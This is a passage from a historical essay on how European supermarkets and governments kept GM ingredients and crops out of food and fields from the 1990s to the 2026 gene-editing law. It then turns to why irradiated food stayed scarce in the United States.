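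Supermarkets could also drop GM ingredients cheaply. Just over 150 of Tesco's 20,000 own-brand products, less than one per cent, contained GM soya or maize. Stores could buy soya from Brazil or pay to keep non-GM American beans separate, and in most processed foods soya is a minor ingredient whose source doesn't affect the taste.

Shoppers also had little reason to want GM ingredients. Horst Reichenbach, a senior European Commission official, said in 1999 that people accept the risks of driving because the benefits are obvious, but that it was hard to name a comparable benefit of GM food. Tesco acted after a survey in which one customer in four wanted GM products off the shelves, according to Farmers Weekly's *Food giants join GM ban*. When members of the House of Lords asked Marks & Spencer how many customers had demanded its ban, the company said a rather small percentage had, but even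 fewer had asked for GM food. A store could lose customers by keeping GM ingredients and would lose almost none by dropping them, so objections from a minority were enough to get them removed.

Mohorčich adds that consumers had stopped trusting official reassurances. In March 1996, after years of insisting that beef was safe, the British government admitted that people were probably catching a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE ("mad cow disease"). The first GM soy arrived that year. Retailers also came to see the American biotechnology companies as arrogant and as a liability.

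Nick Kalaitzandonakes and Jos Bijman tested part of this explanation in a *Nature Biotechnology* article, described in CropChoice's *Food company policies affect biotech acceptance?* (2003). They compared Britain, Switzerland, Belgium, France, Germany, Italy and Japan, where consumers had similar attitudes to GM food, and found that store bans tracked the market share of own-brand products more closely than those attitudes. Bans were widespread in Britain and Switzerland, where own brands were strong, and absent in Japan, where own brands were weak. Schurman's theory predicts this pattern, but seven countries that also differ in many other ways are not enough to settle the matter. The test is also not fully independent, because Bijman was one of the two people who had made the own-brand argument a year earlier.

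Spain is perhaps better evidence. It grew more GM maize than any other European country, and Spaniards were among the Europeans least opposed to GM food. Yet by early 2000 Spanish food retailers had excluded GM ingredients too. French companies owned or part-owned three of the largest chains and extended their no-GM policy to Spain.

The theory is weaker at explaining the timing. British supermarkets had the same structure in 1996, when GM soy arrived, as in 1999, when they rejected it. Their structure explains why they were easy to pressure, but it still took pressure from others to make them act.

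### How labels kept GM ingredients out

In 1998 the EU required a label on food in which GM soy or maize could be detected. Some stores went further and labelled oils and additives made from GM crops, even though these contained no detectable GM material. From April 2004 the EU required labels on these ingredients too, and companies had to keep records of GM material from farm to shop.

Labelling led suppliers to remove GM ingredients before shoppers had a chance to react. In mid-1999 the two largest Dutch retailers, Albert Heijn and Laurus, asked the makers of their own-brand products to declare any GM ingredients. Most suppliers removed the ingredients rather than label them, though the retailers had not asked them to. Levidow and Bijman found the same effect across northern Europe.

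It is much less clear that a label would have put shoppers off. The labelled tomato paste sold without protest even after the row over soya had started, and it disappeared only when Sainsbury's removed GM ingredients from its whole own-brand range. GM soya cooking oil stayed on sale in Britain throughout. Its sales did not change when it had to carry a label in 2004, according to an article in The Conversation that cites the oil's distributors. The article is largely unsympathetic to the campaign, and buyers of cheap cooking oil may not be typical. Still, both cases suggest that labels worked mainly by frightening companies.

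By 2005 the exclusion was nearly complete, judging by companies' stated policies. Greenpeace asked 60 of the largest food retailers and manufacturers in the EU about their policies, and GMWatch's *We won't sell it! Majority of EU retailers say no to GM* (2005) reproduces the results. Forty-nine had a policy against GM ingredients in their own brands, throughout the EU or at least in their main market. Eight more had such a policy in some countries, and two did not reply. Only the Dutch group Ahold, which owns Albert Heijn, admitted using GM ingredients, in three to five own-brand products.

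Greenpeace had an interest in the survey's result. It had spent years demanding these policies, and it published the names of companies that disappointed it. The United States was also suing the EU at the World Trade Organization over lost exports, and Greenpeace wanted to show that shoppers and companies, not EU law, had caused the loss. The survey relied on what companies said about themselves, so it is good evidence of what they were willing to promise in public and weaker evidence of what was in the food. The promises do have some support, because Greenpeace volunteers searched supermarkets for GM labels after April 2004 and found very few, and a company that used GM ingredients without a label would have been breaking the law.

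The promises covered only the supermarkets' own brands. In 2014 Marks & Spencer began selling a few American sauces and biscuits with GM ingredients, and said its commitment on its own food was unchanged (Genetic Literacy Project, *Marks & Spencer joins Tesco in selling more GMO foods*, 2014). In 2015 the five biggest British chains listed about 60 labelled GM products on their websites. Nine were pet foods and the rest apparently imports from North America or Israel. There is no sign that these products provoked a boycott.

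### Meat, milk and eggs

GM soy still reached Europe's farm animals, whose meat, milk and eggs need no GM label. Campaigners tried to stop this too, and partly succeeded for some years. The supermarket chain Iceland promised in February 2000 to switch all its animal products to non-GM feed by the end of September. Tesco, Marks & Spencer and others made similar commitments, especially for poultry and eggs.

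Most of the British pledges did not last. Asda dropped its pledge in 2010 and Morrisons in 2012. Tesco, Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer and the Co-op had followed by 2013, leaving Waitrose as the only large chain still excluding GM feed. Campaigners protested, but shoppers did not noticeably react.

The campaign against GM animal feed lacked several of the conditions that had made the first campaign easy. Animals eat far more soy than people do, so keeping non-GM soy separate for feed costs much more, and Walker says that by the end it had become "prohibitively expensive". Shoppers could not tell from a label whether a store had given up on non-GM feed. Because the meat itself contained nothing modified, stores could also tell worried customers that the feed made no difference to what they ate.

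German supermarkets have kept GM feed out of some products and not others, which helps to separate these causes. *Gentechnikfreie Lebensmittel im Supermarkt in Gefahr* (Hamester 2026) reports what eight German chains told Greenpeace about their own brands in 2025. Nearly all the eggs, poultry and drinking milk came from animals on non-GM feed. The share of pork labelled as such was mostly in the low single figures, for example 1.8 per cent at Aldi Nord and 2 per cent at Lidl. For beef it ranged from zero at Netto to 88 per cent at Lidl. The same customers buy milk and pork in the same shops, so their opinion of GM crops can't explain the difference. Hamester attributes it to cost. Dairies separated their feed years ago under pressure from consumers, but the pork trade has more stages, and keeping the feed apart through all of them is expensive.

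Germany also has a voluntary green seal reading "Ohne Gentechnik" ("without genetic engineering"), which the government introduced in 2009. Britain had no equivalent. Germans spent about 18.1 billion euros on food with the seal in 2025, two-thirds of it on dairy products, according to VLOG's *"Ohne Gentechnik" market grows to over 18 billion euros*. VLOG awards the seal and so has an interest in its success. The seal lets stores that pay more for non-GM feed get credit for it with shoppers, which probably helps explain why German chains kept their policy on milk and eggs while most British chains gave theirs up.

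### Store policies in 2025–26

Supermarkets are less united about gene editing, which changes a plant's own DNA, usually without adding a gene from another species. In Greenpeace's 2025 survey, only Aldi Nord and Aldi Süd said they did not want to stock gene-edited products. Rewe and its discount chain Penny wanted strict rules and labels but did not rule out selling such products. Lidl, Kaufland, Edeka and Netto took no clear position. In Britain, the Co-op said in 2021 that its ban on GM ingredients included gene editing, according to GMWatch.

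In May 2026 a group of retailers wrote to members of the European Parliament to ask for labelling and traceability of gene-edited food. Rewe was the only big supermarket group among the signatories listed in Demeter's *European food retailers call for labelling, traceability and patent protection of NGTs*, and most of the others were organic food companies. In June the EU adopted its new law on gene-edited plants anyway. From July 2028 most of these plants will need no risk assessment, and food made from them will need no label, according to GMWatch's *Review 606*. The law still requires labels for older GM crops.

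England had already allowed unlabelled gene-edited food in late 2025. In June 2026, however, a High Court judge ruled that officials had wrongly advised ministers about their power to require labels (Case, 2026, *Minister misled on gene editing labelling rules*).

These changes will test how much the supermarkets' refusal depended on labels. Darroch (2026), in *Dutch shops to stock more GM food after EU relaxes rules in 2028*, expects more such food in Dutch shops once the law applies. If animal feed is a guide, that is probably right. A chain that wants to keep gene-edited ingredients out will have to pay for its own tracing, and its customers won't be able to tell which rivals have stopped excluding them.

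### Whether stores led governments or followed them

| Date | Companies | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1997 | | Austria bans a GM maize |
| March 1998 | Iceland announces its own-brand ban | |
| End of 1998 | | EU approvals of new GM crops have stopped |
| March 1999 | Large chains from several countries form the buying consortium | |
| April 1999 | Tesco and Unilever drop GM ingredients in Britain | A British minister defends GM food on the same day |
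| June 1999 | | Five governments say they will block new approvals |
| Early 2000 | Spanish retailers have excluded GM ingredients | |

The first national ban came a year before Iceland's announcement, and approvals had stopped before the large chains acted. So the supermarkets did not start the political resistance to GM crops, though they may have strengthened it by showing ministers that the food industry would not fight for the technology.

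British supermarkets, however, acted without their government's lead. Officials told Iceland that it would never find non-GM crops, according to Farmers Weekly's *Iceland non-GM stance anti-British* (1999), and Tesco changed its policy despite a minister's defence. By the time Marks & Spencer dropped GM ingredients, ministers had begun talks with biotechnology companies about a voluntary moratorium on planting, but they still wanted GM crops to succeed. Later that year they put off commercial planting for at least three years. This order of events is consistent with the stores having influenced the government, though the same public anger could have influenced both.

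Public opinion had turned against GM food in most of Europe by 1999, and it is the obvious common cause of the supermarkets' decisions to drop GM ingredients. But the supermarkets may also have helped to turn it. The chain Iceland paid for advertisements that warned its rivals' customers about GM ingredients, and Kalaitzandonakes said the food industry's actions may have influenced consumers' attitudes. He directed a university centre on the economics of agricultural biotechnology, so he may have been inclined to blame the stores, but the effect he described is plausible.

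*Consumer activism, EU institutions and global markets* (2007) concludes that consumers and campaign groups closed the European market against the wishes of the European Commission, in peculiar circumstances and perhaps only temporarily. That seems right for soy. The EU had approved Monsanto's soybean in 1996, and the later halt applied only to new approvals, so it can't explain why manufacturers took the soybean out of their recipes. Governments contributed through the labelling rules, but companies could still use GM soy if they said so on the packet, and hardly any did.

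## Case history: how European governments blocked GM crops

Supermarkets controlled only the ingredients in their own food, so it took governments to keep GM crops out of the fields. The EU approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004, although no law prohibited it from doing so. A handful of governments blocked approvals by withholding votes and signatures, even though the formal rules made approvals hard to stop.

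### How the EU approved a GM crop in the 1990s

Directive 90/220, a 1990 law, set out the procedure for approving GM crops. A company that won approval could sell its crop in every member state (fifteen from 1995), so each government had a stake in every application.

| Step | What happened | Who could block |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The company applied in one country, whose authority assessed the crop and passed it on with a favourable opinion | That country |
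| Objections | Other countries could object. If none did, the first country gave its consent | Nobody, but a single objection forced a vote |
| Committee | Officials from all the member states voted on a proposal from the Commission | Countries with 26 of the 87 votes, though this only sent the proposal on to ministers |
| Council | Ministers voted on the same proposal | All fifteen countries together, since rejection had to be unanimous |
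| Commission | If ministers neither approved nor rejected the proposal, it fell to the Commission to adopt it | The Commission, by waiting |
| Consent | The first country issued the approval, which was valid throughout the EU | That country, by not signing |
| Safeguard clause | Any country could suspend an approved crop on its own territory if it cited a risk | Each country, for itself |

Larger countries had more votes. Germany, France, Italy and Britain had ten each, while Luxembourg had two. A proposal needed 62 of the 87 votes, so 26 were enough to deny it a majority.

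By 1995 the Commission was complaining that no product had got through without an objection, according to von Homeyer's *The Revision of the Direction on the Deliberate Release*, a study of how the EU came to rewrite the directive. But a crop with the Commission's support could still be approved despite almost any number of objections, because governments could reject it only by a unanimous vote, which the country that had put it forward was unlikely to join. Approval still depended, however, on that country signing the consent at the end and on the Commission being willing to overrule most of Europe's governments.

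### The maize that only France supported

The Swiss company Ciba-Geigy, later part of Novartis, sought approval in France for Bt-176, a maize that makes its own insecticide and carries a gene for antibiotic resistance. In committee in April 1996, seven countries voted against it or abstained. When ministers considered it in June, only France voted in favour, and Germany abstained. Since France would not vote to reject its own application, the decision passed to the Commission. The Commission consulted three scientific committees, which all gave favourable opinions, and approved the maize on 18 December 1996.

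The Commission had followed the rules, but in von Homeyer's account most governments, and perhaps all of them, now thought the procedure illegitimate because it had allowed the Commission to approve a product that nearly every country opposed. Early in 1997 Austria, Luxembourg and Italy used the safeguard clause to ban the maize. The Commission's scientists dismissed their reasons and Italy dropped its ban, but when the Commission proposed in November 1997 to lift the other two, it failed to get a majority. Britain, Ireland, Belgium and Denmark withheld their support along with Austria and Luxembourg, and the six had 27 votes, one more than they needed to block the proposal. Britain and Ireland were friendly to GM crops, so their refusal is good evidence that governments were defending their own authority as well as responding to fears about maize.

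France then turned against the crop it had sponsored. On 12 February 1997 the prime minister, Alain Juppé, barred French farmers from planting Bt-176 but allowed imports. Axel Kahn, the geneticist who chaired the official committee that had judged the maize safe, resigned the next day, according to *The GMO case in France* by Kuntz, a French plant scientist who is very hostile to the campaigners. A new left-wing government allowed planting that November under a special monitoring programme, but halted approvals of GM oilseed rape and beet because both can cross with wild relatives.

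The French halt on oilseed rape had wider consequences than the bans on maize, which applied only in the countries that imposed them, such as Austria. France had put forward several of the rape applications and so had to sign the final consent for those crops. By not signing, it kept them out of the whole EU. It didn't invoke the safeguard clause or offer any other legal basis. The Commission declared the halt illegal in October 1998 and began proceedings.

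In September 1998 France's highest administrative court suspended the authorisation of Bt-176 maize after Greenpeace complained that nobody had properly assessed its antibiotic-resistance gene. Greenpeace lost the case in November 2000, but by then its complaint had kept the maize off the French market for over two years.

### From scattered bans to a moratorium

The last approvals came in 1998. BioCentury's *Timeline lengthens for GM approvals* (1999) dates them to April, and Scott's *Euro GM moratorium ends* to mid-1998. The dates probably differ because approval had two stages, with national authorities issuing their consents some time after the Commission's decision.

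More governments moved to block or delay GM crops that autumn. Greece banned a GM oilseed rape in October. Britain announced an agreement with the industry to postpone commercial planting of weedkiller-tolerant crops for one year and insect-resistant crops for three. Denmark made a similar one-year agreement in November. Because the British and Danish agreements were voluntary, they did not break EU law.

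Britain used the time for farm-scale trials comparing wildlife in GM and conventional fields. The results, published in October 2003, were awkward for both sides. Fields of GM beet and oilseed rape had fewer weeds and fewer of some insects because the weedkiller worked so well, but GM maize was better for wildlife than conventional maize. In March 2004 the government approved the maize with conditions. Its owner, Bayer, abandoned it within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. By 2004 no British farmer had grown a GM crop commercially, although Britain had argued against a moratorium throughout.

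In December 1998, at the European Parliament's prompting, the Commission raised the idea of an EU-wide moratorium with Europe's environment ministers, who showed no interest. Six months later, several of them demanded one. In between, the big supermarkets had dropped GM ingredients. In May 1999 *Nature* published an experiment in which pollen from insect-resistant maize harmed monarch butterfly caterpillars, and the Commission put applications on hold. (Later research found the risk negligible for most such maize, though higher for Bt-176.) Belgium was also dealing with a scandal over dioxin in chickens and eggs.

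The ministers met in Luxembourg on 24 June and talked for twenty hours. France wanted a formal moratorium, but Britain objected that this would be illegal, and the Council's lawyers agreed that ministers could not suspend a directive in force, as Hansard (1999) records. Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg instead issued a declaration promising to use their powers to prevent new authorisations until the EU had adopted rules on labelling and tracing GM products. Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden signed a milder statement calling for stricter rules, according to edie's *EU environment ministers freeze GMO authorisations*. Britain, Ireland, Portugal and Spain signed neither. Down To Earth's *Moratorium on GMOS* (1999) quotes the German environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, as saying "It will be a de facto moratorium" and adding that ministers could not legally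 call it that.

The five countries had 30 votes, enough to deny any crop a majority but far too few to reject one. The Commission could have approved crops over their objections, as it had done with Bt-176. According to BioWorld, it responded to the declaration by saying it had "a clear legal obligation" to go on processing applications. But it approved nothing for almost five years. The moratorium therefore depended as much on the Commission's reluctance as on the five governments' refusal, and the Commission was reluctant because of what had followed the maize decision. In December 1999 its most senior environment official said it was unlikely to sue even the countries with national bans (Mann 1999), although its scientists had found no new evidence to support Austria's ban.

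France and the other governments had already stopped approvals before they made the declaration. A Commission spokesman told The Independent beforehand that the declaration's purpose was to underline "current practice".

### How a minority got stricter rules

The Commission had set out in 1993 to make Directive 90/220 less strict, because it thought Europe was falling behind the United States and Japan in biotechnology. But the directive that replaced it in 2001 was considerably stricter. It limited how long an approval could last, required companies to monitor their crops after approval, broadened the risk assessment and gave the public access to registers of trial sites. This reversed the usual pattern in EU environmental law, in which the Commission proposes strict rules and governments weaken them.

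At first only Austria, Denmark and Luxembourg wanted much stricter rules. France joined them in 1998, Greece and Italy by mid-1999, and Belgium and Germany later. Von Homeyer attributes these countries' disproportionate influence to their power to block approvals. The Commission and the governments that favoured GM crops wanted approvals to resume, and the blocking countries would allow this only in return for tougher laws.

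The blocking countries kept the moratorium in place after they had the new directive. In July 2000 the environment commissioner, Margot Wallström, called the moratorium illegal and said she would push governments to restart approvals as soon as they had agreed on the principles of the new law. They agreed on it that December, but then wanted to see further proposals on labelling, tracing and liability before they would discuss restarting approvals, according to a Reuters report in GMWatch's *EU says GMO "ban" to stay until at least mid-2001* (2000). The five countries had already named labelling and tracing as their conditions in 1999. France had been asking since July 1998 for traceability, which meant giving each GM crop an identifying code and passing it along the whole supply chain.

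Seed companies had a reason to accept stricter rules, because one demanding procedure that led to approval everywhere would have served them better than a lenient directive under which no crop could win approval. The patchwork of bans and voluntary halts also made it impossible to plan for a European market. But when the Commission offered in 2000 to restart approvals if producers would follow the new rules before they became law, the plan failed, partly because producers would not agree to the terms.

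The strict countries did not get everything they wanted. The European Parliament had at first sought rules on liability for damage, a ban on antibiotic-resistance genes and measures to stop genes spreading to other plants, but it got little more than promises and longer deadlines. The stricter rules also shut out the small breeders whom many campaigners wanted to protect. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti note in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that approval now often costs several tens of millions of euros, which only large multinationals can afford.

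### Greenpeace, Green parties and BSE

Environmental groups had lobbied the EU on genetic engineering since the early 1990s without much success. In 1996 Greenpeace, which runs only six or seven campaigns at a time, made GM crops one of them. It lobbied in Brussels and in national capitals at the same time before the ministers' vote on Bt-176 that June, and von Homeyer thinks this significantly influenced many governments. Greenpeace also lobbied the Greek environment minister to propose the moratorium. Greece did call for one, and its deputy environment minister had written to his counterparts in May 1999 to argue for it, according to Coss (1999).

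The evidence linking Greenpeace to the Greek proposal is as direct as such evidence usually gets. But the account of the lobbying comes from an interviewee who also described how Greenpeace plans its campaigns and was probably an insider. Much of von Homeyer's chronology also relies on a Friends of the Earth newsletter. And France, which had twice as many votes as Greece, led the alliance for a moratorium, and French politicians had their own reasons for doing so.

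The Green party joined the French government in June 1997, and its environment minister, Dominique Voynet, called for a halt to all new authorisations a month before the Luxembourg meeting. But France had first retreated on GM maize under Juppé, a conservative, and the government that included Greens allowed farmers to plant the crop. Of the five countries that signed the declaration, only France and Italy had Green ministers. Germany's environment minister was also a Green, but Germany signed the milder statement. Green ministers can therefore explain some of the push in 1999, but not why so many countries resisted GM crops.

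BSE is a stronger candidate. On 1 November 1996, months after the British government's admission about infected beef, the French newspaper *Libération* greeted the first American GM soy with the headline "Alerte au soja fou" ("Beware of mad soya"). Kuntz argues that French ministers were already nervous because of an earlier scandal, in which doctors knowingly gave haemophiliacs blood products contaminated with HIV. A former prime minister and two other former ministers stood trial over it in early 1999. After that, ministers took a personal risk by approving a product that might later prove harmful, and almost none by refusing it.

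BSE cannot explain which governments blocked GM crops, though. Britain had by far the most infected cattle, but its government opposed the moratorium. Austria found its first case only in 2001, four years after banning GM maize. The scare probably made people across the continent less likely to believe official reassurances, and campaigners and sympathetic ministers turned that distrust into policy.

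In April 1997 more than 1.2 million Austrian voters signed a petition against genetic engineering in food and farming. The petition came after Austria's ban, so it did not cause the ban, but it would have made the ban very hard to lift. In several countries campaigning seems to have made it harder for governments to back down in this way. That would fit Harrison's guess that protest mattered a good deal without being the main cause, but this kind of evidence could not confirm a figure.

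### What the destruction of field trials achieved

Activists began destroying GM field trials in France in June 1997, starting with a Monsanto trial of oilseed rape. In 1999 they also attacked public research, including rice plants in a greenhouse. In 2001 a Paris court ordered the agriculture ministry to reveal which municipalities had hosted trials, which made the sites easy to find. Activists destroyed 25 in the summer of 2003 alone.

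Public research suffered badly. INRA, France's national institute for agricultural research, tried to save a trial of virus-resistant grapevines by inviting local people, many of them opponents, to supervise it. Other activists destroyed it twice, and INRA gave up. The last French field trial, of poplar trees, ended in July 2013 when a minister did not reply to a request to extend it. Some of this work might have answered the campaigners' questions about how GM plants behave outdoors.

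Researchers cancelled projects because of unclear regulation and an uncertain market, according to a survey for the European Commission summarised in Times Higher Education's *Putting GM trials back on the table* (2003). Destruction of trials was not the main reason for the decline across Europe, and the number also fell in countries where hardly anyone attacked them.

Courts in both countries were often lenient. In September 2000 an English jury acquitted 28 Greenpeace volunteers, including Peter Melchett, of criminal damage to a field of GM maize. José Bové, the farmer who led many of the French actions, was convicted several times but served only one prison sentence for destroying GM plants, about six weeks in 2003. A French appeal court acquitted the 54 people who had destroyed INRA's vines, ruling that the government should never have authorised the field trial. France's highest court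 later overturned that decision.

It is harder to say whether the destruction changed public opinion. Kuntz complains that ministers suggested the activists had a point by promising tighter rules for trials while condemning the destruction. But most of the destruction came after the public had turned against GM food and approvals had stopped, so it can't have caused either. It may have helped to keep the subject in the news.

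### The end of the moratorium and the WTO ruling

The European Commission approved a GM sweetcorn, Syngenta's Bt-11, on 19 May 2004. Officials and ministers had failed to reach a decision, so the Commission decided alone, as it had in 1996. The approval allowed companies to sell the corn as food, but not to grow it. Johan Vanhemelrijck, who spoke for the biotechnology industry, called it "a step forward, but not really a very big one".

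The United States, Canada and Argentina had taken the EU to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003, and the new labelling and tracing rules had taken effect in April 2004. The trade case may have forced the EU to change its position, but the timing is equally consistent with the blocking countries' own terms, since they had promised in 1999 to keep blocking until such rules existed.

In September 2006, the WTO's panel found that the EU had applied a general moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003 (WTO, 2006). The EU had categorically denied this, even though five governments had announced their intentions in writing. The panel found undue delay in 24 of the 27 applications it examined, but it rejected many of the other claims (USTR, *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*). It also faulted the national bans because the governments had not based them on a proper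 risk assessment, although there was enough evidence for one.

The ruling required the EU to decide whether to approve GM crops, but did not require it to approve them. The panel did not rule on whether the crops were safe, or on whether the EU could have such a demanding approval law. In February 2008, seventeen months after the ruling, the EU was still holding technical talks with the three complainants.

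That same month France banned the planting of MON810 maize. According to Kuntz, President Nicolas Sarkozy's government had conceded the ban to environmental groups in negotiations the previous year. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against the ban in September 2011, and France's highest administrative court annulled it that November. The government issued a new ban in 2012, the French court annulled that one in August 2013, and another government issued a third before the 2014 sowing season. The French parliament then put the ban into law. Governments kept losing in court because the safeguard clause required evidence of a risk, but the cases took so long that farmers could hardly ever plant the maize legally.

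### The 2015 opt-out

In March 2015 the EU changed the rules so that countries no longer needed such evidence. Under Directive 2015/412 a government may forbid the planting of an EU-approved GM crop for other reasons, such as land use, farm policy or the effect on other farmers. It can ask the company to leave the country out of the application, or pass its own ban afterwards. It may not ban imports or sales for these reasons.

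Seventeen countries had opted out completely by that autumn. Belgium opted out only for Wallonia, and Britain only for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The companies did not contest the requests.

Governments still block GM crops for the rest of the EU, even though the 2015 opt-out lets them keep the crops off their own land. Supporters of the opt-out had hoped it would end the blocking. The only GM crop the EU has approved for planting since 1998 is a BASF starch potato, which it approved in 2010 and BASF stopped selling in Europe two years later. The opt-out gave opponents of GM crops secure national bans, but the countries that wanted new crops have gained nothing from it because the EU has approved none since.

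The Commission has meanwhile approved dozens of GM crops for import, usually when there was no majority among governments for or against. It has been much less willing to approve planting in this way. Livestock farmers would protest loudly if imported feed ran short, whereas few European farmers have pressed as hard for GM seed.

### The 2026 law on gene editing

Gene editing reopened the argument over GM crops. The French small farmers' union Confédération Paysanne and other campaign groups brought a case, and in July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made with the new editing methods fell under the GM rules. Governments asked the Commission to study the consequences, and in 2023 it proposed a separate law for what it calls new genomic techniques, or NGTs. The European Parliament gave the law final approval on 17 June 2026. It covers plants whose own DNA scientists have altered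 at a chosen point, and plants given a gene from a species they could cross with. The law sorts these plants into two categories, which EUbusiness describes in *Euro-Parliament gives final go-ahead to new GMO techniques for plants* (2026).

NGT-1 plants have a limited number of genetic changes that conventional breeding could have produced. Once an authority has verified this, the law treats them as ordinary plants. They need no risk assessment, and food made from them needs no label, although seed bags must say NGT-1 and a public database will list the varieties. NGT-2 plants have more extensive changes and stay under the GM rules, which require a risk assessment, authorisation, tracing and labels. Governments may still forbid farmers to plant NGT-2 crops.

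The law applies from 17 July 2028, and until then all these plants remain under the old rules, according to the European Commission. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category. At Parliament's insistence, plants edited to tolerate weedkiller or produce an insecticide, the two traits campaigners fought over in the 1990s, cannot count as NGT-1.

Most gene-edited plants could still qualify. Regnault-Roger and colleagues, who support the technology, report that 92 per cent of the known applications make small changes that switch a gene off, and that only 59 of more than a thousand studies aimed to make plants tolerate weedkillers.

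Opponents object mainly to the loss of labels and tracing. In AgNavigator's *EU embraces 'product-based' gene editing rules* (2026), Luigi Tozzi of the campaign group Safe Food Advocacy Europe says the law would create "invisible and undetectable" plants. Friends of the Earth Europe says that nobody will be accountable if the plants cause harm, and that companies such as Bayer and Corteva will be able to patent traits that also occur in nature because the law lacks safeguards. Parliament's announcement contradicts the patent complaint, describing safeguards for farmers and an exception for natural traits. In its statement in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026), Friends of the Earth also says it expects no products to be ready for several years.

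In September 2026 Slovakia asked the Court of Justice to annul the EU's new GMO law, and a group led by German organic plant breeders brought a separate case (GMWatch, *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*). More than 300 organisations and public figures had urged Slovakia to sue. Austria had voted against the law, and its organic farmers' association, BIO AUSTRIA (2026), wants the government to support the Slovak case. In England, campaigners had won their case over labels on gene-edited food, and the High Court was due to consider in November what ministers must do in response (Case, 2026, *Gene-editing regulations face High Court remedy hearing*).

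The new law keeps the approval procedure, the labels and the national bans for older GM crops. Even GMWatch, which regards the law as a serious defeat, points out that the industry has been unable to roll back these restrictions. The restrictions have now lasted about 28 years.

This is a large reversal for gene editing. In 2018 opponents won a court ruling that edited plants should face the same rules as other GM plants, but eight years later Parliament and most governments decided otherwise. The restrictions on older types of GM crop have lasted partly because each new crop needs its own authorisation, which gives a determined minority of governments another chance to delay it. NGT-1 plants will need only a technical check. Governments will have no vote on their risks and no right to opt out, and opponents will need a majority for a new law to change that.

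## Case history: why irradiated food stayed legal but scarce

European governments kept GM crops out of fields by refusing to approve them. American and British regulators approved irradiation for many kinds of food, but few companies used it. In the early 1990s many American food companies avoided it because they feared protest. When supermarkets tried selling irradiated beef around 2000, most shoppers saw no reason to pay extra for it.

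### Approval in the United States

American law counts a source of radiation as a food additive, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must find each use safe before anyone can sell the food. The FDA approved irradiation of wheat flour in 1963, to kill insects, and of potatoes in 1964, to stop them sprouting. The next approval, for spices, came almost twenty years later, according to Prejean's *Food Irradiation: Why Aren't We Using It?* (2001), a Harvard law student's paper. Pork and fruit followed in the mid-1980s, poultry in 1990 and red meat in December 1997. Meat and poultry also needed a rule from the Department of Agriculture, which took about two more years each time, so irradiated beef could not go on sale until February 2000.

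Unlike GM soy, irradiated meat offered shoppers a benefit, a lower risk of food poisoning. Government scientists estimated at the time that contaminated food killed as many as 5,000 Americans a year. Microbiologists measure a germ's resistance to radiation by its D value, the dose that kills 90 per cent of the population. Each further dose of that size kills 90 per cent of the survivors. The most resistant salmonella has a D value of 800 grays, so the 3,000 grays allowed for poultry leaves fewer than one bacterium in 5,000 alive. The dangerous *E. coli* found in ground beef has a D value of at most 400 grays, so the 4,500 grays allowed for chilled meat leaves fewer than one in 100 billion.

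But processors hardly used the method. In 2000 they irradiated about 9.5 per cent of the spices sold to American consumers and only 0.2 per cent of the poultry, although irradiating poultry had been legal for most of a decade. Slow regulators can explain why so little happened before the 1980s, but not why processors irradiated so little poultry once it was legal.

### Boycott threats against food companies

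The Holmes Report, a trade magazine for the public relations industry, reported in 1993 that campaigners had threatened many food producers and supermarkets with boycotts if they adopted irradiation. The most aggressive group was Food and Water Inc., a small organisation separate from the later Food & Water Watch. Another group, the National Coalition to Stop Food Irradiation, had demanded a recall when a division of Quaker Oats put irradiated mushroom pieces into its packaged rice and noodle dishes. Quaker Oats and Heinz both pledged not to sell irradiated food. New York, New Jersey and Maine banned or suspended its sale.

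According to Clift's *Food Irradiation: Zap It!*, a magazine article that supports the campaign, more than 1,000 companies made similar pledges, including McDonald's, the A&P supermarkets and the spice company McCormick. Clift doesn't say where the number comes from. Many of these companies probably had no plans to irradiate anything, in which case the pledge didn't change what they did.

The meat companies are more informative because they had a use for the technology. Hormel told the magazine The Holmes Report, "We think it has applications, but we're not going to fight consumers." This is about the most direct evidence in the case that public opposition kept irradiation scarce, since the company saw a benefit and gave that opposition as its reason for forgoing it. The associations of turkey and chicken producers also said they would wait until consumers wanted irradiated poultry. But ConAgra,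 another meat company, said its reasons were financial. The magazine also had some reason to play up the activists' power, because its readers made their living by advising companies on controversies.

In the same article, The Holmes Report blamed the industry's timidity for an outbreak in early 1993, when contaminated hamburgers from the Jack in the Box chain killed a two-year-old and made about 300 people ill. The criticism was unfair, because irradiating beef was still illegal. Prejean notes, though, that this outbreak and others like it helped get beef irradiation approved.

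### Irradiation plants and the link to nuclear power

Campaigners also tried to block irradiation plants. Vindicator, a Florida company, first chose Lakeland, where residents defeated the plan, and then Mulberry. Mulberry's commissioners passed a one-year moratorium and later voted four to one to ban businesses that handle hazardous materials. The State Attorney's office then advised that only the state could decide the matter, and a judge overturned the ban. Protesters picketed the plant when the first irradiated strawberries came out, and Food and Water Inc. ran advertisements warning that irradiated food "might kill you". The berries sold well anyway, according to The Holmes Report.

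Opponents had more success in Nogales, Arizona, where a company wanted to build what would have been the world's largest food irradiation plant. Food and Water Inc. and other national groups sent speakers and videotapes to the local campaign, and the county's board of supervisors voted unanimously against the project. Who made the decision seems to have mattered as much as how strongly people objected. In Mulberry the local authority also sided with the protesters for a time, but it did not have the final say.

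Residents had a specific reason to worry. In 1988 a plant owned by Radiation Sterilizers leaked radioactive material, and the clean-up took more than a year and cost taxpayers several million dollars. Campaigners also argued that the government was promoting irradiation to find a commercial use for nuclear waste. Their argument had some history behind it. President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme, launched in 1953 to promote civilian uses of nuclear technology, had encouraged food irradiation, and one of the two radioactive materials the FDA allows, caesium-137, comes from spent reactor fuel.

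By 2000, however, the only radioactive material American food irradiators used was cobalt-60, which reactor operators make on purpose from ordinary cobalt, and some plants used none. SureBeam, the company that led the push into ground beef, produced its electron beams with electricity, and it still went bankrupt. Fear of nuclear power may explain much of the early opposition, but it can't be the main reason SureBeam's beef didn't sell.

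### Britain, Germany and the EU directives of 1999

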